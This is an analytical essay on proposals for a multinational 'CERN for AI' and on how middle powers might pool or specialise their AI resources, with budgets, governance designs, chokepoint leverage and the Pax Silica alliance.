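Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, wants one for safety (*A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, 2023). Chatham House, a British think tank, has asked whether the model could bring "depoliticized cooperation" to AI governance. CLAIRE, a European research network that has used the term "CERN for AI" since 2018, uses it to mean publicly owned computers and pre-competitive research (*CERN for AI*). Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, would combine many countries' and companies' resources in a single civilian project (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*). The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes one facility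 for all frontier training runs, with an international agency supervising how the models leave it.

In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a Science|Business article, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed. CERN is based on a binding treaty between governments.

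Even a close copy of CERN might be the wrong institution. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that physics projects like CERN have few military uses and can include rival states. Members of a frontier AI project would be building something they urgently wanted to keep from their rivals.

### Five designs

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues leaves the most undecided. Middle powers could join as founders or as research partners, and contribute money, chips, data or people. The work would take place at a few core sites, fewer than the number of members. Governments would supervise an appointed leadership that made the daily decisions. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them, and whether a member's access should depend on what it had contributed. Leaving these choices to the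 founders makes the blueprint easy to support, but countries that disagree about publishing the model weights could all support it and quarrel later.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes its proposed institution in more detail. Membership would start with EU states, the other countries in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each government would have one representative on the board. Some of each government's votes would depend on how much money it contributed, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. An executive director would run the institution day to day, two boards of independent experts would advise and audit it, and companies could advise but not govern. Full members would get votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members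 would pay less and have less access.

One proposal is to set up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take public and private money and set its own pay. EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking, was running ten months after the European Commission proposed it. But it missed its recruitment target in 2023 and had only 36 staff.

The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, the 2024 report behind this design, budgets €31.5 billion for three years. The project would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two AI chips, and put them on no more than five campuses. Chips would cost €13 billion, buildings and cooling €6.5 billion, networking €5 billion, staff €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. The report's own assumptions imply about €0.6 billion more for networking and about €0.6 billion less for energy, which leaves the total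 roughly unchanged. But the report sized the project to be competitive in 2026, and one starting now would need far more chips.

Public AI's *Airbus for AI*, named after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing, argues that middle powers face structural barriers to building competitive frontier models separately. Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, writing in the Taipei Times (2025), propose a laboratory with public and private backers that would train a family of general models and publish them for anyone to adapt. They estimate that companies such as Mistral and Cohere could then shift up to 70 per cent of what they spend on the initial training of general models to specialised models and products.

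Unlike Airbus, which sells its aircraft, this laboratory would give its models away. If downloading the joint model could save Mistral its training budget, it would do so whether or not France had paid for the model. The design therefore has the same free-rider problem as a military alliance, but no treaty to reduce it. Taylor and Tan could answer that contributors would choose which languages and industries the models served best. That may be enough to persuade a government to contribute, but probably not a company.

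Belfield's design is the only one of the five led by the United States. Close allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and France would contribute money, talent, energy and their places in the chip supply chain. He bases the design on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a lead American contractor works with companies from the partner countries, and three tiers of partners get different shares of the technology and the work. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies would use the finished AI model over a network, or licensed organisations in their countries would hold copies of the weights.

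Belfield considers giving every member a veto, one vote, or votes in proportion to the money it contributes. He expects Washington to reject all three, because its partners could block or outvote it. Instead, Washington would consult them and then decide. The partners could complain or leave, but they would have no shared right to direct how the contributions were used, so under the definition of pooling used here, they would pool their contributions only in part.

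Allies would have some bargaining power before signing. Belfield suggests they could threaten to build a rival project from Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. He is not sure Washington would believe them, because Japan and South Korea depend on American protection against China. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a discouraging precedent because Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists but had no say in decisions and were denied access to the bomb after the war.

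Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could soon start a joint project, which he calls the Moonshot. He doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would risk their ties with Washington by joining, but would keep membership open to them. A small group of exceptional founders would run the project like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to help politicians and the project's staff understand each other, but the czars would have no part in technical work. Member governments would own the shares and could sell some later. They could not withdraw their money early, which would give them a reason to stay. Other countries could buy guaranteed access without full voting rights.

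| Design | Members | Who decides | Who gets the result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Middle powers, to be agreed | Appointed leaders, under government supervision | Probably members, under licence | No total; see below |
| CERN for AI | EU and its neighbours, Britain, Canada | Board of governments with partly weighted votes | Licensed companies; everyone, for models it publishes | €30–35 billion over three years |
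| Airbus for AI | Middle powers and their companies | Left open | Everyone | No total |
| US-led partnership | United States, close allies, companies | Washington, after consultation | United States first, then allies | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Moonshot | EU, Canada and Australia at first | Founders, with czars as go-betweens | Member governments, as owners and first customers | About $500 billion over four years |

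### The $500 billion budget

Leicht's budget is the largest of those for middle powers, and he gives enough detail to check it. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures and others given earlier.

| Item | Leicht's figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | 3 million chips at $92,000 to $100,000 each, buildings included |
| Keeping voters and industry on side | $80 billion | More than all the staff |
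| Staff | $65 billion | The separate groups add up to $62.5 billion |
| Teams and technology of existing companies | $25 billion | About half of the middle powers' AI sector |
| Computing until the data centres open | $25 billion | 20 months at the price Anthropic pays for xAI's cluster |
| Grid and power generation | $10 billion | About $2 million per megawatt |
| Energy | $3 billion | Less than a year at full power |
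| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | The first 18 months only |
| Total | $486–511 billion | Leicht gives about $500 billion |

The items in the budget add up to its total. The energy figure makes sense if most of the chips arrive late in the four years. Otherwise it looks too low, because the data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost €3 billion to €3.7 billion a year at the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour that the Centre for Future Generations assumed. An error of a few billion would hardly change the total, but if chips cost a third more than Leicht expects, it would rise by almost $100 billion. Leicht says he is not an expert on data centres.

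The $80 billion is an unusual item for a research project. It would lower electricity prices for industry, pay regions that host data centres, and give cash to people whom AI harms. Leicht calls the package bribes. The other designs include no such spending, though they would need support from the same voters.

The Moonshot would cost $125 billion a year over four years, roughly half a per cent of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht compares the total to the special debt packages that Germany has taken on by itself. The coalition could borrow the money, but its governments would have to prioritise the project over everything else they could borrow for. Spending would also continue after the four years, because the chips wear out or become outdated and Leicht expects the project to need subsidies for the foreseeable future.

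### Why the blueprint looks so much cheaper

Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's total is about 24 times the cost of that cluster, mostly because the two figures cover different things.

The $6.6 billion covers the electricity for one run and the cost of the chips for the part of their useful life that the run takes up. It excludes the researchers. The $20.6 billion is the full price of the hardware in one cluster, so adding the two figures would count some chips twice. Neither is an annual budget, according to a note in the blueprint, since a leading company may pay for several such projects in a year.

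To stay at the frontier, a project would have to keep buying clusters. The blueprint assumes that the price of the leading cluster rises 1.9-fold each year. At that rate, buying one each year from 2027 to 2030 would cost $11 billion, $21 billion, $39 billion and $74 billion, or about $145 billion in total. In the Centre for Future Generations' budget, buildings and cooling add 36 per cent to the price of the hardware. Adding the same share brings the total to $197 billion, about two-thirds of what Leicht sets aside for chips and data centres.

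The two proposals therefore disagree much less about prices than they seem to. Abecassis and colleagues give only the cost of entering, while Leicht gives the cost of entering and staying for four years. He also includes $80 billion for politics and assumes far higher pay. His technical corps of 3,000 would be paid $3.3 million each a year, whereas the Centre for Future Generations planned for the same number of staff at €500,000 each.

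Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher cited in the blueprint, forecasts that costs will rise faster, with clusters reaching hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. If he is right, even Leicht's budget is too small.

### Do the members have enough?

The blueprint's case for a joint project depends on three claims, one of which is that the middle powers have enough combined resources. Abecassis and colleagues write that existing and planned computing power will probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up will probably take significantly more investment.

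The EU's five planned gigafactories would have more than 500,000 AI chips, compared with the 400,000 that the Centre for Future Generations wanted in 2024. If a joint project could use all of them, it could plausibly train a large model, and newer training methods would let it spread the work over five sites with little loss of efficiency. But the EU has committed about €20 billion to AI infrastructure, roughly the price of one leading cluster in 2028. At the blueprint's growth rate, the leading cluster would cost almost twice as much a year later. Companies at the frontier can pay for part of that increase with revenue from customers, but a joint project would have to ask its members' parliaments for more money.

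The answer also depends on who joins. The blueprint's count of chips covers every G7 member except the United States. That includes Britain and Japan, which Leicht expects to stay out at first. Brookings is confident that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and talent to preserve meaningful control over their technology, which is much easier than reaching the frontier. To use those assets, it proposes that governments first make binding promises to buy from one another's suppliers.

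### Can cleverness replace scale?

Abecassis and colleagues also argue that the partnership need not match American spending, because it could use its resources better. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which they say achieved performance "below but comparable to frontier models" at lower cost. These examples are good evidence that a clever developer can follow the frontier cheaply, but only weak evidence that it can reach the frontier.

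Leicht adds that the few million dollars often quoted for Chinese models cover only a final training run. The developer also needs compute for the experiments before that run, for later stages of training, and for the AI agents that help its researchers. He thinks new approaches deserve some money but are unlikely to succeed. A company with many chips and excellent researchers is more likely to find the next breakthrough, and if someone else finds it, the company can apply it on a larger scale.

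The Centre for Future Generations argues, by contrast, that the EU should pursue several neglected lines of research rather than try to beat American companies at the methods they know best. Examples are systems that combine neural networks with formal logic, and systems that provably stay within set limits. Companies tend to copy each other, so a public project could add most by trying approaches they ignore.

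Suppose the institution backed five such programmes, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a major breakthrough. The chance of at least one success would be 41 per cent, so it would still be more likely that all five failed, and the true odds could be much worse. The programmes would also have to share the chips. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that a portfolio needs more computing power than a single line of research, and that any promising method will probably need a great deal more before it yields a competitive model.

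Better methods therefore allow more to be done with a given number of chips but do not remove the need for them. A coalition might find a better method and lead for a while, which would be very valuable, but it could not count on finding one or on keeping it to itself.

### Does shared control protect sovereignty?

Finally, the blueprint claims that members would be safer with a model they governed together than with one they bought, because no single government could cut them off with a letter, as Washington did in June 2026. Abecassis and colleagues add that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from everyone else.

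Voting rules can still allow some members to cut off another. Suppose Germany has 30 per cent of the votes, France 25, Britain 20, Canada 10 and several smaller states 15, and major decisions need two-thirds. Germany, France and Britain together have 75 per cent, so they can decide without Canada. To block a decision, Canada needs the support of Germany or France, or of Britain and some of the smaller states. Suppose Washington threatens to impose tariffs on every member for as long as the project serves Canada's defence ministry. The three large members might vote to suspend that service, and Canada would have paid a tenth of the cost of a model it could not use.

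Rules made for good reasons could have the same effect. Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to be able to punish misconduct by suspending a member's voting rights, restricting its access to sensitive technology, or expelling it. Such penalties seem necessary for a project with valuable secrets, but the other members would decide what counted as misconduct.

The founders could reduce this danger by writing each member's access into the treaty and letting a vote change it only for listed offences. Storing a copy of the weights in each member country would protect members further, but it would also give thieves more places to steal them from. With either safeguard, Canada would be in a much stronger position than a customer with an account at an American company. Shared control protects sovereignty if the members agree on access before they train the model.

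A joint project would do little to reduce dependence on American chips. Leicht thinks buying them is the hard part, because a government that restricts exports of frontier models would be unlikely to let other countries buy the chips to build their own. He wants the coalition to threaten to withhold its own supplies to the chip industry if the US blocks chip sales, and he doubts the project could survive without that threat. The risk of being blocked would also grow if the project succeeded, because American officials might ignore a European project they expected to fail but reconsider once it produced a good model.

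### Whether half a project is worth having

Leicht argues that every cheaper version of the Moonshot faces the same dilemma as fast followers. A project too small to reach the frontier would be inadequate if the United States withheld its best models and unnecessary if it kept selling them. He accuses the European Commission in particular of weakening good ideas, such as the gigafactories.

A European programme called ALT-EDIC is an example of what he fears. In it, 16 countries set out to train language models on a total budget of under €100 million, according to the Centre for Future Generations. That is about €6 million per country, enough to pay two of Leicht's technical staff for about a year.

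Abecassis and colleagues had already argued the opposite, that the investment "is not all-or-nothing". Even a project that fell short of the frontier would bring researchers home, build up data and computing sites, make it cheaper to develop applications, and help governments learn to use AI. If AI progress slowed, members would still have useful infrastructure.

But the blueprint's next sentence largely concedes this point by acknowledging that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce the members' vulnerability. Both sides thus agree that a failed project would not make its members independent. They disagree about whether the by-products would justify the spending, and neither has estimated their value.

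A coalition could recover some of the money if the research failed. About 78 per cent of the Centre for Future Generations' budget would buy chips, networks and buildings, which the Centre suggests renting out in that case. The comparable share of Leicht's budget is about 60 per cent. But chips last only about four years, so a coalition that gave up after two would have lost half of their useful life. It could not recover the payments to voters or most of the staff pay.

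Belfield suggests a compromise between the two positions. His project would begin with a single cluster and one frontier training run, and members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. CERN also grew in stages, building one accelerator after another.

A pilot could save money, but the delay could reduce the chance of success. Suppose that, as far as the members know, a $500 billion project is equally likely to have a 40 per cent chance of success or none. If they commit everything now, their overall chance is 20 per cent. If a $30 billion pilot could show which case they were in, they would stop half the time. Their overall chance would still be 20 per cent, but their expected spending, including the pilot, would fall from $500 billion to $280 billion. But if the frontier moved so far ahead during the delay that the better case offered only a 20 per cent chance,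 the pilot would cut their overall chance to 10 per cent.

Leicht has reason to worry about delay. He expects the leading companies to guard their methods more closely and rely more on their own AI agents, so hiring their former staff will bring in fewer secrets each year. A pilot could show whether good researchers would come, but it would not test one of the biggest risks, which is that the US government might refuse to let a large project buy chips even if it had allowed a small one to.

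A smaller project looks more sensible if the aim is more modest. A coalition that wants to survive a cut-off of a few weeks, or to have a good model for Polish hospitals, does not need a frontier model, and a project costing a tenth of the Moonshot might serve it well. Governments would have to state this aim openly, since they would waste the most money by promising independence while funding only a research programme.

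Leicht himself does not expect anyone to build the Moonshot, because he predicts that no cabinet will approve $500 billion for a technical bet it considers speculative. He offers his essay both as a plan and as a way to show sceptics how absurd the price is. He would rather see middle powers negotiate access to American models and make themselves useful to American companies, though he admits that this would leave their future partly dependent on others.

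### Another racer or a better standard

Many people who worry about dangerous AI once liked the idea of a CERN for AI because they hoped cooperation would replace competition. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version would be one more laboratory trying to catch up with the others, and that it would stay two or three generations behind unless they paused. According to the post, a project that merged the leading companies and slowed them down would help but is unrealistic, since even Mistral would resist a merger.

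The post favors a treaty banning the most dangerous developments, followed by an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It takes this position because it sees AI safety as lacking enforcement and political will more than research. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe would have more reason to support a new laboratory.

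The Centre for Future Generations wants its proposed institution to study the reliability of AI as a scientific problem. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to set thresholds for dangerous abilities and tighten security when a model crosses them. They hope other developers would follow its example. Abecassis and colleagues expect a joint project to influence other developers through hiring. If a responsible project attracted scarce researchers, its rivals would have to act more responsibly to keep theirs.

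That could work even for a laboratory behind the frontier, if it were close enough to offer interesting work. But a project under pressure to catch up may cut corners itself. Leicht, for example, would copy the structure of the leading companies because there is no time to experiment, and hire their staff for their methods. But his project would not need to win consumers quickly, so it could avoid products that are addictive or dangerous for children.

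Belfield's partnership could reduce the number of competing projects. If its first models succeeded, private and national projects would gradually join it, and the largest training runs would happen in one well-guarded programme. He compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. In his judgement, it ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility.

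He expects more safety mainly because the allies would have a clear lead, which would give them time to test their models, and because one leader would find it hard to act recklessly in secret when several governments and companies had to know about it. Information that members shared about each training run, such as its date and size, could also reassure China that no surprise was coming.

The lead looks less comfortable than it did in 2024. Recent tests put the best Chinese open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed models, which leaves little time for extra caution. Combining American and allied chips might widen the gap, but it might also convince China to spend more. The second reason also has a problem, because Belfield expects safety to come partly from having several decision-makers, yet in his design only Washington decides. Allies could object to a dangerous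 training run and threaten to leave, but the threat might have little effect if they had no vote, no copy of the weights and no computers of their own.

A middle-power project would add another developer to the race, unless national companies gave up their own frontier efforts to join, as Taylor and Tan hope. A developer some months behind the leaders would probably change their behaviour very little. If the project reached the frontier, the leaders would have another competitor close behind them, and the case for the project's safety would depend on whether its members could agree to slow down when their rivals did not.

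## Dividing the work instead of pooling it

Allies that cannot afford or agree on a joint project can still combine their strengths by specialising. They coordinate by each supplying a different input, without pooling chips, teams or voting rights. An American AI company benefits from a Dutch lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon, even if the two governments never agree on what to build.

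However, specialisation makes the partners more dependent on one another. If five allies pool equal numbers of chips and one leaves, the pool loses a fifth of its chips. If each of the five makes a component that the others cannot replace, any departure stops production once stocks run out. Suppose each ally has an independent 5 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year. The chance that all five keep supplying that year is then about 77 per cent (0.95⁵).

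### When armies specialise

The best evidence on when allies accept this risk comes from armies. In *Use Their Force* (2021), a dissertation with a dataset of more than 550,000 military capabilities, Gannon notes that the United States left minesweepers out of the 600-ship navy it planned in the 1980s. A country can sensibly go without a capability if it trusts an ally to provide it.

In the 2025 study, Gannon used data on national military capabilities from 1970 to 2014 to measure how far the members of each alliance divided the work. He compared this with the alliance's strategic compatibility (how far members agree about the threats they face) and its hierarchy (how unevenly they share influence over security decisions). Alliances with high compatibility and a strong hierarchy divided the work significantly more. Members who fear the same enemy have less reason to suspect that a partner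 will hold back its minesweepers, and a dominant member can settle arguments about who makes what. The finding is a correlation, and part of the causation may run the other way, because allies who rely on each other's equipment have a reason to see threats alike.

If the finding carries over to AI, the American-led coalition should specialise more easily than the middle powers, because it has an obvious leader. Its weakness is compatibility, since some members now worry about the United States as well as China. The middle powers have no leader, and they disagree about how dangerous it is to depend on Washington.

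### Who supplies what

Allies already divide the work in the AI supply chain. The table combines a list from Brookings with Judith Dada's sketch in the Economist, as guywj describes it, and adds Taiwan and the United States.

| Input | Main allied suppliers | What limits their power |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, with German mirrors and lasers | The light source comes from California |
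| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea | An American company, Micron, also makes it |
| Chemicals, wafers and production equipment | Japan | Buyers can develop other sources, given time |
| Manufacture and packaging of advanced chips | Taiwan | It needs foreign equipment and American protection |
| Power and sites for data centres | Canada, Norway | Many other countries can offer them |
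| Industrial data | Germany, Japan | Competing companies hold it |
| Chip designs and frontier models | United States | They need most of the inputs above |

Politics helped to shape this arrangement, though no alliance planned it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. In the late 1990s it joined an American research consortium that was developing the technology, while trade tensions kept out its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon. It later bought the leading American lithography company. ASML therefore owes its monopoly partly to the United States, and it still makes the machines under an American licence.

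### When a chokepoint gives leverage

Chatham House suggests that middle powers can gain influence by specialising until they are indispensable in one part of the supply chain, and cites ASML as an example. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether ASML gave the Dutch government any influence by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations of 2022–2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling immersion machines, an older type than EUV, to China.

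The Dutch appear to have done well. Washington restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, partly to show that it would share the cost. The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but ASML had licences to keep shipping some machines for another year. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

But former American officials said that the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences after Washington objected to the surge. In October 2023 the United States extended its own law to less advanced Dutch machines, and the Netherlands aligned its rules the next year. Washington could have asserted control over ASML's exports from the start, using a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology. When Dylan asked why it had waited, officials mostly cited the value of alliances.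 Some had worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, but none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

These are a few officials' recollections, and they may not like to admit that a small ally worried them. The evidence also covers only an unspoken threat. Still, if American officials did not take ASML's monopoly into account, they are unlikely to do so for a weaker chokepoint.

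Dylan concludes that a middle power gains leverage from a chokepoint only if:

- the stronger state cannot easily find a substitute;
- losing the supply would cost the stronger state more than it costs the middle power;
- the middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough, including in other fields such as finance or security.

ASML meets the first condition and probably fails the other two. The American economy is roughly 24 times the size of the Dutch one. If a halt in deliveries cost the Netherlands a fifth as much as it cost the United States, it would still hurt the Netherlands nearly five times as much relative to the size of its economy. The United States could also stop supplying the light source for ASML's machines.

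Halting deliveries would also take effect slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they have. ASML could do damage sooner by withdrawing the engineers who maintain them. But most of the world's EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the harm would fall first on other members of the allied supply chain.

Using a chokepoint also encourages customers to end their dependence on it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over colonial-era reparations. According to Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026), Japan made 70 to 90 per cent of the world's supply at the time. South Korea responded by paying for domestic production. Japan had itself been the customer in a 2010 dispute with China. According to an article in War on the Rocks, rare earth prices rose as much as tenfold after that dispute, by some estimates,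 and Tokyo then found other suppliers and invested in new capacity. Europe replaced most of its Russian energy in less than two years after the invasion of Ukraine. A chokepoint is most useful in a short dispute, when the other side can grant what the holder wants before it finds a substitute.

### Pax Silica

The United States is trying to organise the division of labour through Pax Silica. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, described the offer when Washington announced it in December 2025. Allies could buy American software and take part in American AI infrastructure, and in return they would give the United States access to their chip manufacturing, minerals and advanced production. Leicht liked the idea because he thought an alliance in which each side needs something from the other would survive changes of government better than one based on shared values.

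He also saw why allies might hesitate. The United States had reportedly just stopped carrying out a technology deal with Britain to win concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy matters. It was also trying to rebuild its own industries in the areas where it needed allies. If the Netherlands expects American factories to replace ASML one day, it has little reason to share its technology. A supplier that expects demand to collapse will also not expand.

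The group grew anyway, with Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands among the new signatories at a Washington summit in June 2026, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The United States promised $50 million in foreign assistance, enough to buy and house about 500 AI chips at the prices in Leicht's Moonshot budget. It also announced Pax Pass, a platform to help AI supply-chain products move between members. The EU joined at the end of the month, after France initially opposed it. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September, one fewer than ITIF's timeline showed for August.

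In August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the separate statement on access to AI. According to Brookings, the draft describes signing Pax Silica as a commitment and says signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target is an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined it and also signed Pax Silica. The draft is undated, and Reuters could not find out whether the department would send it.

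The letter matters to middle powers because it does not name China. A joint European, Japanese and Korean model could also count as a duplicative initiative if Washington disliked it. Japan and South Korea would have the most to lose from having to choose between Washington and the coalition, since they depend on American protection. Without them, a middle-power coalition would lack most of the allied supply of memory chips and chip materials. Even an unsent letter may make governments hesitate to found their own coalition, because they cannot tell in advance what Washington would consider a conflict.

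A smaller group has since gone further. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that ten countries signed a declaration in November against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that they agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a shared endeavour. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, dismissed the group as an exclusive small circle. The group has the Korean memory and the Japanese materials, but it lacks the lithography because it does not include the EU, Germany or the Netherlands.

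### What the middle powers could do with their strengths

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", a mixture of pooling and specialising. Middle powers would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. These countries would work inside Pax Silica on supply chains and alongside it on models, data and procurement. Japan would contribute robotics and precision engineering, South Korea would contribute memory chips and competitive models, and Europe would contribute money and a large market.

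The plan focuses on AI for factories and machines, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there and accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore wants the coalition to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where buyers may refuse a Chinese controller at any price.

Brookings calls the goal modest but expects the effort to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, whereas existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide tens of billions. The expected cost is of the same order of magnitude as Leicht's $500 billion Moonshot. Unlike the Moonshot, though, a half-finished version would still be useful, since a secure system for running a railway does not lose its value because another country has a better chatbot.

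Leicht himself prefers a closer partnership with American companies, which he proposed in an essay called "Alliance Engine". As *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) summarises the proposal, American companies would supply the models and Europe would supply industrial data, expertise and manufacturing. Europe would also host data centres that are hard to build in the United States. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Each side would need the other, so neither could easily break the bargain.

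Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks this would repeat Europe's experience with American search engines and app stores. In her November article, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), she argues that profits go to the side with better alternatives, and that no long-term contract lasts when circumstances change. A model embedded in a factory would have access to information about the factory's processes, customer contracts and profit margins. Once the factory had built its systems around that model, it would have no alternative.

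Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a German factory and an American AI company can earn 100 together. Without a deal, the factory could earn 40 with another supplier and the AI company could earn 10 elsewhere. If each gets what it could earn without the deal and they split the remaining 50 equally, the factory gets 65 and the AI company 35. Once the factory can no longer switch suppliers, its alternative is worth nothing, and the same bargaining gives it 45 and the AI company 55. If it could still earn 30 by switching to an open-weight model, it would get 60.

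The example supports Caffarra's warning about relying on one supplier, but it also points to a weakness in her case. She writes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the American frontier and that Europeans are adopting them widely. If so, factories have an alternative, as long as they keep it easy to switch. Her own solution, a European stack from computing power upwards, would face the same shortage of money and dependence on American chips as a joint project.

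Caffarra is more persuasive about which side depends more on the other. She points out that there are two app stores and 2 million apps. An app store needs apps but can do without any particular one, just as an American AI company can do without any particular German factory. Manufacturers would have more bargaining power if they negotiated as a group. Leicht accepts that the relationship would be unequal. According to the summary of his interview with Reed (2026), the United States would still hold more leverage and would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry.

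The case for deployment, the practical use of AI, starts from a similar position. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In the interview, Leicht said one reason that getting the best model a few months late might not matter much is that a country gains little from discovering a new material first if the material takes 24 months to become a product. He added that the advantage of being first could grow as factories automate and each improvement leads more quickly to the next.

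Deployment requires reliable access to models, and Leicht proposes that countries trade for it, an arrangement he called "compute-for-access" in the 80,000 Hours interview. A country would build data centres that American AI companies need and in return get guaranteed access to their models, on terms at least as good as those for American commercial customers. Equal terms would not have protected that access in June 2026, when American customers lost Fable 5 too.

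Middle powers could also use their place in the supply chain to try to stop everyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The LessWrong post that calls a CERN for AI a distraction argues for a treaty against the most dangerous developments, and a coalition of suppliers could try to enforce one by withholding machines and materials. The coalition would need neither its own model nor $500 billion. But companies' existing chips would keep working, and better methods would let developers do more with them. Washington would also resist a threat to its whole AI industry much harder than a request for access. Suppliers could slow the production of new chips, but they would probably need American and Chinese consent to do more.

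### Fast or slow progress, large or small gap

The best strategy depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy defines four scenarios by the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best models and cheap ones. "Chokepoint World" combines fast progress with a large gap. Judging by their names, "Transform or Die" has fast progress and a small gap, "Tiered Access" has slow progress and a large gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" has slow progress and a small gap. The table matches the strategies above to these conditions. Apart from the advice on chokepoints, the matching is an inference.

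| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Deploy cheap models widely and compete on products. A joint frontier model would waste money. | Trade for access, and use the time to build shared capacity. |
| Fast progress | Deploy quickly and stay able to switch models. Long contracts with one supplier are risky. | Use chokepoints to keep access. A joint frontier project is worth its price only here, if anywhere. |

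How much a delay matters depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the best cheap model is always six months behind the best model. If models improve by 10 points a year on some test, the cheap model is 5 points behind. If they improve by 30 points a year, it is 15 points behind. Today's lag of roughly four to seven months could become a much larger disadvantage without getting longer if models start to improve faster.

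Winter-Levy thinks a strong position at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. That makes it a better hedge than a frontier model, which is valuable in only one scenario. But in a Chokepoint World the United States would have the most reason to resist pressure, because it would have a larger lead to protect. Dylan's findings suggest that a chokepoint would then help only a country that could survive the retaliation.

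### The coercion shield

Leicht's Moonshot depends on American chips, so Leicht proposes using the members' chokepoints as a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked chip sales to the project, the members would restrict exports of the lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips that American AI depends on.

The threat is aimed at Nvidia as well as the government. Nvidia cannot stay in business without these inputs, so Leicht hopes it would lobby for the sales to continue. He considers the request modest, because Washington would only have to keep allowing exports to a project it probably expected to fail. He still calls the shield a highly risky bet. The coalition would use up some of its best bargaining assets to protect the project instead of using them to secure access to American models.

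The shield meets Dylan's condition on substitutes, since nobody else makes EUV machines. It looks weaker on harm to the project itself, because a halt in lithography would reduce the supply of the chips the project wanted to buy. The biggest problem is that the United States could retaliate by imposing tariffs or no longer sharing intelligence. Leicht told Reed that no clever AI policy could deal with that.

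Washington could also offer one member a better deal. Leicht imagines Washington tempting Britain with large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. As guywj points out, a coalition that wanted only access to American models could break up in the same way.

Without Japan and South Korea, which Leicht expects to stay out at first, the shield would depend heavily on the Dutch company ASML, and the Dutch government has signed Pax Silica. A 2023 EU law lets a qualified majority of member states respond to economic coercion with measures such as export restrictions, so the Netherlands would not have to act alone, though it would still lose more business than any other member.

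Brookings opposes all such threats, arguing that middle powers would invite the confrontation they want to avoid by using their supplies to apply pressure. In its view, mutual dependence should instead encourage restraint on both sides, and middle powers should protect themselves with stockpiles, several suppliers and software they can move between data centres.

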